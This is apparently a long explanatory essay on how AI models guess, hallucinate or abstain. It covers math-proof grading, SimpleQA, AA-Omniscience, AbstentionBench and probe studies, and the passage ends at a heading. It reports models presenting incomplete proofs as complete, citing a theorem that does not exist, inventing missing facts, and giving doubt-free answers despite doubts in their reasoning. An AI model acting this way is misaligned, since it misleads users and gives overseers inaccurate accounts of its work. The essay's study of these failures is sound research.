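Momus labelled three of its failed proofs as incomplete, and ProofCouncil and UCLA's harness labelled one each. One of Momus's three, its answer to Problem 9, opened with a statement that it was partial but continued largely as if it were complete. If all five count as abstentions, ProofCouncil's risk was 25%, UCLA's 44%, ChatGPT's 50% and Momus's 86%. Some of Momus's disclaimers may have been accidental, because its technical faults caused the harness to insert them into some outputs.

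The systems handled Problem 4, which was beyond their ability, very differently. ProofCouncil made some progress and clearly reported that it had not proved the result. UCLA's harness proved a weaker statement that did not help. Momus relied on two false inequalities, although one referee thought it had noticed that something was wrong. ChatGPT cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, attributing it to an earlier paper by Guth that contains no such theorem.

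ChatGPT never reported a gap, but OpenAI's prompt discouraged it from doing so. The prompt instructed it to work very hard and included the line "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". The result therefore doesn't show how often the model would abstain if the prompt allowed it, though it does show that demanding a complete proof can lead a model to produce one that only looks complete. On Problem 5, ChatGPT presented its proof as complete but misquoted a result at the decisive step. The organisers thought a non-expert would struggle to find the error.

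Such errors take a lot of work to find. The referees often found that a proof explained routine steps in great detail but covered the hardest one only briefly. Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived First Proof, told the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences that a main finding of the round was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

Like most benchmarks, First Proof gave entrants no reason to leave an answer blank, though a blank would have spared the referees this work. It could use an open rubric that deducts points for a wrong proof presented as complete. With a one-point penalty, and with admitted gaps counted as blanks, ProofCouncil would have scored 4, UCLA 1, ChatGPT 0 and Momus −5. The penalty would have rewarded ChatGPT and UCLA's harness for withholding the proofs most likely to be wrong, and the referees could have seen whether either system could identify them.

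## Scoring that makes guessing costly: SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience

Most benchmarks, like First Proof, give no credit for leaving an answer blank, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps explain why chatbots still make things up. In November 2025 they asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain, and "I don't know" would have been better than any of the three responses.

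Researchers call confident, plausible falsehoods hallucinations. A test can count them only if it separates wrong answers from abstentions, as SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience do. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. Each answer is marked as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An ideal model would answer as many questions correctly as it could and not attempt the rest.

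### Why guessing raises the score

When only right answers earn points, some guess always beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove this by assuming a finite list of plausible answers, at least one of which the marker would accept. Whatever probabilities the model assigns to these answers, at least one must have a chance above zero of being accepted. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining scores zero.

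OpenAI illustrates this with a birthday that the model doesn't know. A guess of 10 September has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that guesses would get about 10 more points than one that abstains, and would lose no points for its roughly 3,640 wrong answers. If developers compare several versions and keep the one with the highest score, they will tend to keep one that guesses, even if it doesn't reason about how it is scored.

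Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |

The older model, o4-mini, has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives almost four times as many wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, GPT-5-mini scores higher overall if a wrong answer loses more than about 0.08 points. OpenAI's earlier figures show the same pattern: o4-mini was right on 24% of questions and wrong on 75%, while GPT-5-mini was right on 22% and wrong on 26%.

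Kalai and colleagues then added an instruction to always make a best guess. GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. It had scored lower than o4-mini before only because it abstained. The instruction led GPT-5-mini to answer about another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points, so roughly 9% of the added answers were right. Abstaining on those questions was therefore better unless the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a tenth of the credit for a right one.

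SimpleQA's other measures reduce this problem but don't remove it. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* lists an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It equals twice the first share divided by 1 plus coverage. An extra guess therefore raises the F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess that is more than 20% likely to be right. The threshold cannot exceed 50%, which is too low for questions where errors do serious harm.

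### Ten popular benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined four well-known leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common this kind of marking is. The four leaderboards together use ten different tests. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two are for SWE-bench, which the programming test that OpenAI audited was derived from, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions.

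Of the ten, only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gives little. WildBench uses real conversations with users, and another language model marks the replies out of 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some problems, which can include hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an invented answer.

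Humanity's Last Exam also has models state their confidence and reports their calibration error. Kalai and colleagues explain that measuring calibration error can't replace penalising wrong answers, because a model that got every question wrong but always stated 0% confidence would have no calibration error. Its users would still receive false answers, and some users ignore warnings about low confidence.

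The researchers chose these ten tests for their influence, which suits an argument about the scores that developers compete on. Ten is still a small sample, and some less prominent tests do reward restraint. For example, HELM's larger collection includes a test of social bias in which a question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from an explosion and asks who planted the bomb, and the right answer is that nobody can tell.

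### Putting the penalty in the question

Evaluators can discourage guessing by deducting points for errors, but a model cannot adapt to a penalty it has not been told about. An open rubric avoids this problem by stating the penalty in the question. For example, the evaluator might tell the model that a wrong answer loses one point, so it should abstain if its answer is less than 50% likely to be right. If there were no penalty, the evaluator would instead ask for a best guess.

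Evaluators could add such a sentence to existing benchmarks without writing new questions. They could also repeat the same questions with different penalties to see whether a model abstains more when the penalty for errors is higher, which they cannot measure with a single fixed penalty.

### Four models on SimpleQA

The researchers tested whether open rubrics would give developers a reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. They ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with default settings in February 2026. (A description of the code, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

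The method is a simple consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model compares the two answers.
3. If they agree, the user receives the first answer. If they disagree, the model abstains.

A model that invents a date will often invent a different one when asked again, so disagreement between its answers is a sign of guessing. This check misses errors the model makes consistently.

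Kalai and colleagues scored each model with and without the check, first on the plain questions and then with the rubric stated. They used penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. In the stated rubrics, they expressed the penalty as equivalent partial credit for abstaining because this is easier to understand. The table covers the two lowest penalties. Each cell gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

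| Model | Rubric not stated, L = 0 | Rubric not stated, L = 1 | Rubric stated, L = 0 | Rubric stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

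The check lowered every model's score on plain questions with no penalty, the setup most benchmarks use. It raised the score in every other case, including at penalties of 3 and 9. A developer who looks only at ordinary accuracy would reject a method that prevents many errors.

The size of the trade-off follows from the two columns without a stated rubric, because the score at L = 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones:

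| Model | Right answers lost to the check, per 100 questions | Wrong answers avoided, per 100 questions | Penalty at which the check breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 30 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 13 | 32 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |

The check is worth using with all four models if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Most factual questions easily meet this condition.

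The consistency check raised every score at L = 1 even when the question stated no rubric. Adding a sentence to the question that states the penalty also raised the models' scores without the check, from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4 and from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5. For Grok 4, that sentence raised the score about as much as the consistency check, which requires two answers and a comparison.

Telling models that there is no penalty also makes accuracy a fairer comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 trailed GPT-5 and Grok 4 by 12 points on the plain questions, where it abstained on about a third. With the instruction to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% and the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points, so most of the original gap came from abstaining rather than from a lack of knowledge.

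At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the questions included the scoring rubric, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although it had been instructed to answer only when it was more than 75% confident. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not by enough. This fits an older result from Wei and colleagues, who found, according to The Decoder, that every model they tested was right less often than its stated confidence implied.

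### Do stated penalties resemble ordinary use?

Kalai and colleagues concede that questions with no stated penalty are more realistic, because people seldom tell a chatbot how much a wrong answer would matter. A model could score well on open rubrics by following the stated threshold, yet answer high-stakes questions no more cautiously than trivial ones when no threshold is given. To test for this, an evaluator would need to leave out the penalty and vary the stakes of the questions, for example by asking about both drug doses and film trivia. The researchers accept that such a test could be useful, though someone would have to decide how bad each error is.

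This limits what open rubrics can show about chatbots, but it matters less for businesses that build products on language models. They usually write standing instructions for the model, which could include a threshold, such as 99% for a pharmacy or 30% for a quiz app. The bigger obstacle is that the models tested could not be relied on to keep to a strict threshold, as their negative scores at L = 3 and L = 9 show.

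The result at zero penalty is also weaker than it looks in the table. With no stated rubric, the check makes the model abstain when its two answers disagree. Abstaining would be pointless with a stated penalty of zero, so Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. Unsurprisingly, this did not reduce accuracy. The improvement was only 1 or 2 points and took about three times as much work per question. The evidence at L = 1 is more convincing because the same method won there with and without a stated rubric.

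A larger gap in the argument is that nobody has measured how much leaderboards contribute to hallucination. The experiment shows which method would win under each kind of marking, but not how developers would respond. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its abstentions put it behind an older model on SimpleQA accuracy, so ordinary accuracy is not the only thing that determines what OpenAI releases. Developers can also penalise errors in their own tests and in training without waiting for the leaderboards. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, which is relevant when judging the paper's claim that so much of the problem lies in public benchmarks. However, the mathematical result does not depend on who proved it, and anyone can rerun the experiment with the published code and questions.

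### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

AA-Omniscience includes a penalty in its main score. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *AA-Omniscience*. They work for Artificial Analysis, the company that compiles the Intelligence Index. The benchmark's 6,000 questions, drawn from academic and industry sources, cover 42 topics in six areas: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

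The company replaced the test with version 1.1 in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* states that the new version has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had already published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Models answer once, without tools. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

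The results include three main figures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100 and is equivalent to a penalty of L = 1.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, including partial answers and abstentions.

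A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would get a net score of 0. In November 2025, only four of the 40 models tested had a positive score, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, so this program would have matched or beaten the other 36. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points, mainly because it answered more questions correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus was second with 4.8. In results from before Gemini 3 Pro was added, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI's and xAI's models to accuracy.

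The best net score has since risen to 54. The two versions of the test are not directly comparable, but removing the easy questions lowered most models' scores, so the improvement is unlikely to come from the new questions.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a sample of the questions and compares results on the public and private ones. Across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, the average net score differed by 0.2 points between the two sets, and models ranked almost identically on both. Developers had little chance to train on the public questions before then, so this mainly shows that the two sets are equally hard. If a later model does much better on the public questions, the likely cause will be overlap with its training data.

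### A ranking that depends on the penalty

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%.

These figures are enough to work out how Carbon and Fable 5.1 answered. If Carbon's accuracy is c, its wrong answers are 11% of the remaining 1 − c. The net score therefore gives

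c − 0.11 × (1 − c) = 0.54,

which makes c about 59%. Fable's share of wrong answers is simply 68% minus 46%.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Partial or no answer | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

(Carbon's first three figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) Fable 5.1 gets about 9 more questions in every 100 right, but it also gives 17 more wrong answers. Carbon is ahead only because the net score charges a full point for an error. With other penalties, the scores per 100 questions would be:

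| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 57 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 18 | −130 |

Their order reverses at a penalty of about 0.54, or between 0.5 and 0.6 given the rounding in the published figures. The comparison with Claude Opus 5.5 is probably similar. Opus 5.5 scored 48, and its accuracy is 66% at a slightly lower effort setting. If its accuracy is the same at both settings, it also answers more questions correctly than Carbon, and the order reverses at a penalty of about 0.55.

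Someone brainstorming ideas that they will check anyway may prefer Fable 5.1, because a wrong suggestion does little harm, while a lawyer who might rely on a false citation should prefer Carbon. But the table scores the same answers at every penalty, so it shows only each model's default behaviour. Fable might abstain more if the question stated a high penalty, as the SimpleQA models did. Without that test, we can't tell whether Fable cannot recognise its weak answers or can recognise them but tends to give them anyway.

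Carbon's score at high penalties also depends heavily on the quality of the questions. The marker counted only about 137 of its 3,000 answers as wrong. If the official answers to 2% of the questions (60) were wrong, and Carbon answered all of those correctly, they would account for almost half of its apparent errors. Artificial Analysis has already found faulty questions once, when it revised the test. Developers who want to compare models that make very few errors will need someone to check the disputed answers by hand.

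### What a hallucination rate leaves out

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than declining or answering partially, when it fails to give the right one. A rate of 69% therefore does not mean that 69% of a model's answers are wrong. Fable 5.1 answered about 90% of the questions and got about a quarter of those answers wrong, assuming it gave no partial answers. The same calculation gives Carbon an error rate of about 7%. These error rates are the models' risk, which is what matters to a user who has received an answer.

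The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 20%. It then learns the answers to 20 of the questions on which it had abstained. It now gets 70 right and still gets 10 wrong, so a larger share of its answers are right, but its hallucination rate rises to 10 out of 30, or 33%.

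A model may also have a low rate because it answers very few questions. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. OpenAI points out that small models can sometimes detect their limits more easily, since a model with no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to assess whether that is enough to answer. This is an advantage, but a model that abstains on nearly every question is of little use as a source of facts.

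The same issue arises among much stronger models with Gemini 4 Argon. Its 4% hallucination rate is lower than Carbon's, but its net score is not among the top three, so its accuracy can be at most about 48%. It would overtake Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer were several times the credit for a right one. Buyers should look at accuracy and the hallucination rate together, then calculate a score with their own penalty for wrong answers.

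Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% in its Intelligence Index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Carbon receives about 10.3 of the possible 15 points and Fable 5.1 about 8.4, despite Fable's higher accuracy. A program that never answered would receive 5 points, more than a model that answered 40% of the questions correctly and 60% incorrectly.

This is a small step towards what Kalai and colleagues want, which is to change the main scores and not just publish hallucination tests beside them. The 5% for avoiding hallucinations is the only part of the index whose published method rewards abstaining. The updated version of Humanity's Last Exam has twice that weight and still counts only right answers, even though the model is asked for its confidence.

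### From short questions to long answers

People often ask language models to write something longer than a date or a name. A model that declines to give someone's birthday when asked directly may still include one in a biography, because biographies usually have one. The Decoder reports that SimpleQA's creators left open whether accuracy on short questions predicts accuracy in longer answers with many facts. The same question applies to AA-Omniscience.

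There is good reason to expect a difference, because a model can only answer or abstain on a short question, whereas in a long answer it can leave out one doubtful detail, mark another as uncertain and still help the user with the rest. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained cannot capture phrases such as "I would guess". In a conversation, the model may also have to either correct an earlier error or add to it, for example when it has made up a court case and the user asks what the judge decided.

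An evaluator could test this directly by collecting short questions that a model declines to answer, requesting a longer text that would normally include the answers, and counting how often the model invents them. Follow-up questions could show whether it corrects an invention or builds on it. If the model leaves out most of the facts it does not know, its restraint on short questions carries over to longer writing. Otherwise, its AA-Omniscience score is weak evidence of its reliability as a writer.

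It is also harder to score long work in a way that rewards restraint. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work run by Artificial Analysis, a document scores zero if it misses any requirement on a list or contains any material hallucination. The hallucination rule strongly discourages a model from adding doubtful details that nobody asked for. But when a model does not know a required fact, it scores zero if it admits the gap or if the judges catch it inventing an answer, while an invention they miss might pass. For required facts, the test therefore gives the same incentive to guess as an ordinary benchmark.

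Partial credit would fix this. A document that met nine of ten requirements and clearly marked the tenth as not established would score lower than a complete one, but higher than one with an invented tenth. Artificial Analysis also has tests in which a model works through a long office task and can formally give up. It tells the model to do this only if the task is truly impossible, and not "to escape difficulty". That instruction suits a test of how much a model can do, but a company that wants to know whether the model will hand over work beyond its competence needs a different instruction and a score that gives some credit for doing so.

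## AbstentionBench: whether models recognise what they cannot answer

Every question in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience has an answer, though a model may not know it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta's research laboratory, used more than 35,000 questions to test whether models abstain when a question can't be answered. Suppose, for example, that a vet prescribes 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram of a dog's weight, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give without saying what the dog weighs. A chatbot that names an amount has made up a weight. Models from 2024 and early 2025 often failed to abstain in such cases, and the ones trained to reason at length did worse.

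### Six kinds of unanswerable question

The researchers sorted the questions into six kinds, which can overlap. The dog question is theirs, and the other examples here are illustrations.

| Kind | Why there is no definite answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has established it | Who was the first person to use fire? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize? |
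| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who is Japan's prime minister now? |
| Subjective | It depends on personal views | Is city life better than country life? |
| Underspecified context | A necessary fact is missing | How much prednisone should the dog get? |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the asker means | What is the population of Springfield? |

The team reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept 17. They made three more from well-known tests of mathematics and science by copying problems and deleting everything before the final question. A word problem might then read only "How many apples does she have left?" They kept the original problems in the test too, so a model that abstained on everything would not do well.

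A reply can count as an abstention without the words "I don't know", for example if it points out what is missing or answers only part of the question. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, judged whether each reply abstained, and it agreed with people on 88% of a sample. If it misjudged 12% of replies in every dataset, no model could score below 12% or above 88%. Some scores were close to zero and others close to perfect, so the judge's errors must be concentrated in certain datasets, where the scores are less reliable.

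The main score is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. AbstentionBench also measures precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high, so the models' main fault was answering when they should have abstained.

### Bigger models did little better

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and several versions of Meta's Llama. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions whose answers nobody knows, and nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, had the best averages, but no model was best on every dataset.

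Average recall hardly changed with model size across the versions of Llama 3.1, which range from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on answerable questions was also a poor guide to how reliably a model would abstain. More accurate models abstained more reliably on arithmetic problems with missing information but less reliably on questions with outdated answers, perhaps because a model that has learned more facts is more likely to have an old answer to give.

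A standing instruction describing when to abstain raised recall without a significant loss of precision. The researchers consider this useful in practice but say it does not fix a "fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty". Their result counts against that phrase, because an instruction adds no information about the dog's weight, so a model that abstains only when instructed could already detect that something was missing.

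### The effect of reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were made from. The two were DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, made from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1, made from Qwen 2.5 32B. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, which one might have expected to help them notice a missing fact.

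Abstention also fell on mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train reasoning models most heavily. The training made s1.1 more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on answerable problems, but when a problem lacked a necessary fact, s1.1 often invented one. Raising its reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, while its abstention stayed level on one dataset of incomplete problems and fell on another.

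The developer of Tülu 3, a series of models, released a copy after each stage of training, which helps to locate the cause. Training on example answers, and then on preferences between answers, improved abstention on most kinds of question, though not on those with missing context. The last stage, which rewards answers that software can check, made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that such clear-cut rewards push models towards definite answers. Kalai and colleagues found the same incentive in benchmarks.

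The reasoning often included doubts that were left out of the final answer, so a user who reads only the answer would miss this warning.

The evidence on reasoning is limited. The 24% comes from only two pairs of models, and giving OpenAI's o1 more reasoning had mixed effects. The judge's 88% was measured on replies by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so it is weak evidence of how well the judge handles reasoning models.

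The models AbstentionBench tested are all now old. Some later models abstain more often when they don't know a fact, as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA, but those questions were not flawed. Results from 2026 on some of the same datasets cover newer but small models, which still often tended to answer unanswerable questions. These results don't show how the largest models of 2026 would do.

### A flawed question and a model's own limit

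A careful reader can spot that the dog's weight is missing without knowing any medicine. But whether a model can solve a particular integral depends on the model, so reading the integral isn't enough to tell. A tester can therefore label a question as flawed once, for all models, but to label a problem as too hard, the tester has to let each model try it, and try it again after any further training.

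Yang and colleagues asked models to decide, before attempting each problem, whether to solve it themselves or hand it to a stronger system. The test had 490 mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to competition questions, and the models included the GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 families. Every model chose to solve more problems than it got right in a separate attempt. On 722 Python programming problems, two small Qwen3 models chose to solve nearly all of them but got only 56% and 68% right.

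A model can attempt the right number of problems without choosing the right ones. After Yang and colleagues trained one of these models on examples, it chose to attempt 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems, very close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79% of its choices between attempting a problem and asking for help were right, slightly fewer than if it had never asked for help.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) instead asked models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. All were overconfident, but most tended to give higher estimates to tasks they went on to solve than to tasks they failed. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Anthropic's models did improve.

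The researchers then offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for each success and charging $1 for each failure. Each model had a 50% chance of being able to do each task, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. GPT-4.1 continued to earn about nothing, even with its earlier failures in its context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the contracts. It became no better at predicting which tasks it could do, but its predictions were already slightly better than chance, so declining more contracts raised its profit.

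All the models made roughly sensible decisions given their own estimates. They accepted bad contracts because they expected to succeed, which suggests that the fault lies in the estimates. One limitation is that the researchers had to switch off reasoning for both experiments, because otherwise a model could solve the whole task before predicting whether it would succeed.

In a third experiment, models were allowed to reason as they worked on 499 of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, and they estimated their chance of success after every step. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and reasoning models predicted no better than others. Faulty tests may explain part of this overconfidence, because a model that rightly expected its fix to work would look overconfident if a test wrongly rejected it. The 82 faulty problems that OpenAI found could account for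 up to 16 percentage points of the overconfidence.

More recent models show the same bias. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares models' predicted and actual success rates on two sets of tasks that they carry out by typing computer commands. GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model tested, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. All the models predicted lower success on the harder set, but their actual success fell by more.

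### Signals inside reasoning models

The doubts that reasoning models express before giving a firm answer to a flawed question suggest a different fault. The model may have the information it needs to stop and still not stop. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Nanjing University looked for this information in five reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,000 mathematics problems that earlier researchers had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact or the question itself, and told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem couldn't be solved.

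One problem used an invented operation, ⊗, whose definition an editor had removed. A model treated ⊗ as addition and confidently answered 0. With the original definition, the answer is −2/3.

| Model | Abstained | Invented what was missing | Reached no conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22% | 23% | 54% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 35% | 27% | 38% |
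| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 19% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 17% | 31% |

Four of the five models failed to abstain on more than half of the problems, but they more often gave no answer than a false one. They repeated their reasoning until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens, sometimes after stating that information was missing. AbstentionBench stopped reasoning models after about 4,000 tokens and made them give a final answer. Part of the 24% drop may therefore come from forcing an answer, if the models would otherwise have kept reasoning without giving one.

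In the Nanjing study, larger models in the same family abstained more often, unlike in AbstentionBench. The two results may be compatible, because that study used only mathematics, and AbstentionBench also found that models better at arithmetic were better at rejecting incomplete arithmetic problems.

Liu and colleagues next interrupted the failed runs and asked for an immediate answer. Where the model had reasoned in circles, it said "I don't know" at some interruption in 53% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. Where it had invented a missing fact, it said this in only 19% to 47% of cases. They also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and over 80% of the explanations were correct. Because this request reveals that the problem has a flaw, the correct explanations show that the models can find the flaw when told to look, but not that they had already noticed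 it.

The researchers also tested the models' internal activity, rather than their written output. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. By the end of the reasoning, the probe could tell the two apart with over 80% accuracy for most models, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that the models' activity contains information about whether a problem can be solved, but the probe could instead be detecting traces of the artificial editing. Even if the information is there, the models may not use it.

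Liu and colleagues then had software insert a strict instruction not to guess, and end the reasoning, whenever the probe indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable. On 284 unanswerable problems that people had checked, abstention rose from 17–54% to 61–78%. Accuracy on 284 answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points, or about seven problems.

The method works, but it is weaker evidence for the claim that models "err knowingly". The inserted instruction states that there are signs of missing information, so the model is given the probe's result in plain words. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, abstention rose from 17% to 61% with the full method but only to 26% without the instruction. A useful control would insert the same instruction into every problem, whatever the probe indicated. If abstention rose as much and accuracy on answerable problems did not fall, the probe would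 be unnecessary.

### A choice between answering and abstaining

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined a model's decision to answer or abstain before it writes anything. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Insufficient", and subtracted it from the highest score among all other tokens. A positive difference means the model leans towards answering. In 97.6% of cases, the difference correctly predicted whether the full reply would abstain.

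They tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, including the recent Qwen 3.5, on three datasets that AbstentionBench also uses. The models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with individual models ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The models also leaned towards abstaining on 32% of the answerable questions, so simply making them more cautious would be a poor remedy.

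The researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component of a model to find which ones affect whether it answers or abstains. They trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, then applied pressure to open or close them all. The gates that resisted this pressure identified the components that affected the decision, typically about 5% of the total. Components that pushed the model towards answering tended to come earlier in its processing, while those that pushed it towards abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

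Strengthening the abstaining components up to threefold cut false answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20% but raised needless abstentions from 32% to 42%, the usual trade-off from moving a threshold. Another result fits less well with the account of an early push and a late correction. When the researchers removed the components that favoured answering, far more decisions switched from abstaining to answering (32%) than the other way (3%). They explain that these components also carry much of the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions, so their labels describe only part of their function.

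A small classifier trained on the activity of these components was right about whether to answer 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own leaning. It also reduced needless abstentions from 32% to 13%. These results are the best evidence here that models contain usable information that their answers don't reflect. The classifier also beat the models' own leaning on two datasets not used in its training, by an average of 7 percentage points.

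Most of this improvement was available without knowing which components make the decision. HaMI, an existing method that reads a model's activity more broadly, reached 79% on the same test. The location still matters, since a classifier that read the same number of other components did no better than the models' own leaning.

Nguyen and colleagues studied only unanswerable questions and did not test whether the same components detect problems that are merely too hard. Yang and colleagues provide some evidence on such problems. They trained a classifier to predict which mathematics problems each of two unmodified Qwen3 models could solve, using the model's internal activity as it read them. They averaged the classifier's performance on solvable and unsolvable problems, so always predicting success would score below 0.5. The classifier scored about 0.70, while the models' own choices scored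 just over 0.5. On science questions, the classifier scored at most 0.56.

Such a classifier may be recognising problems that are hard in general, since most small models fail competition problems. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the Qwen3 models to make the choice themselves. To separate general difficulty from each model's own limits, they compared the models' choices on the 722 programming problems with the results of an unrelated model, OLMoE. The choices had correlations of 0.22 to 0.32 with each model's own success rate after controlling for OLMoE's results, but only 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's success rate after controlling for the model's own. The trained models had therefore learned something about their own limits as well as about difficulty, though with correlations this small, many individual choices were wrong.

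## Setting a confidence threshold with an error guarantee

A classifier that uses a model's internal activity can sometimes predict mistakes better than the model's own choice to answer or abstain. But a firm that can tolerate errors in 5% of answers still needs to know what confidence score to require, and how sure it can be that the error rate will stay below 5%. Statistical methods can set this threshold from a sample of marked answers. They work if new questions resemble the sample, but can fail badly otherwise.

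### Four ways to estimate confidence

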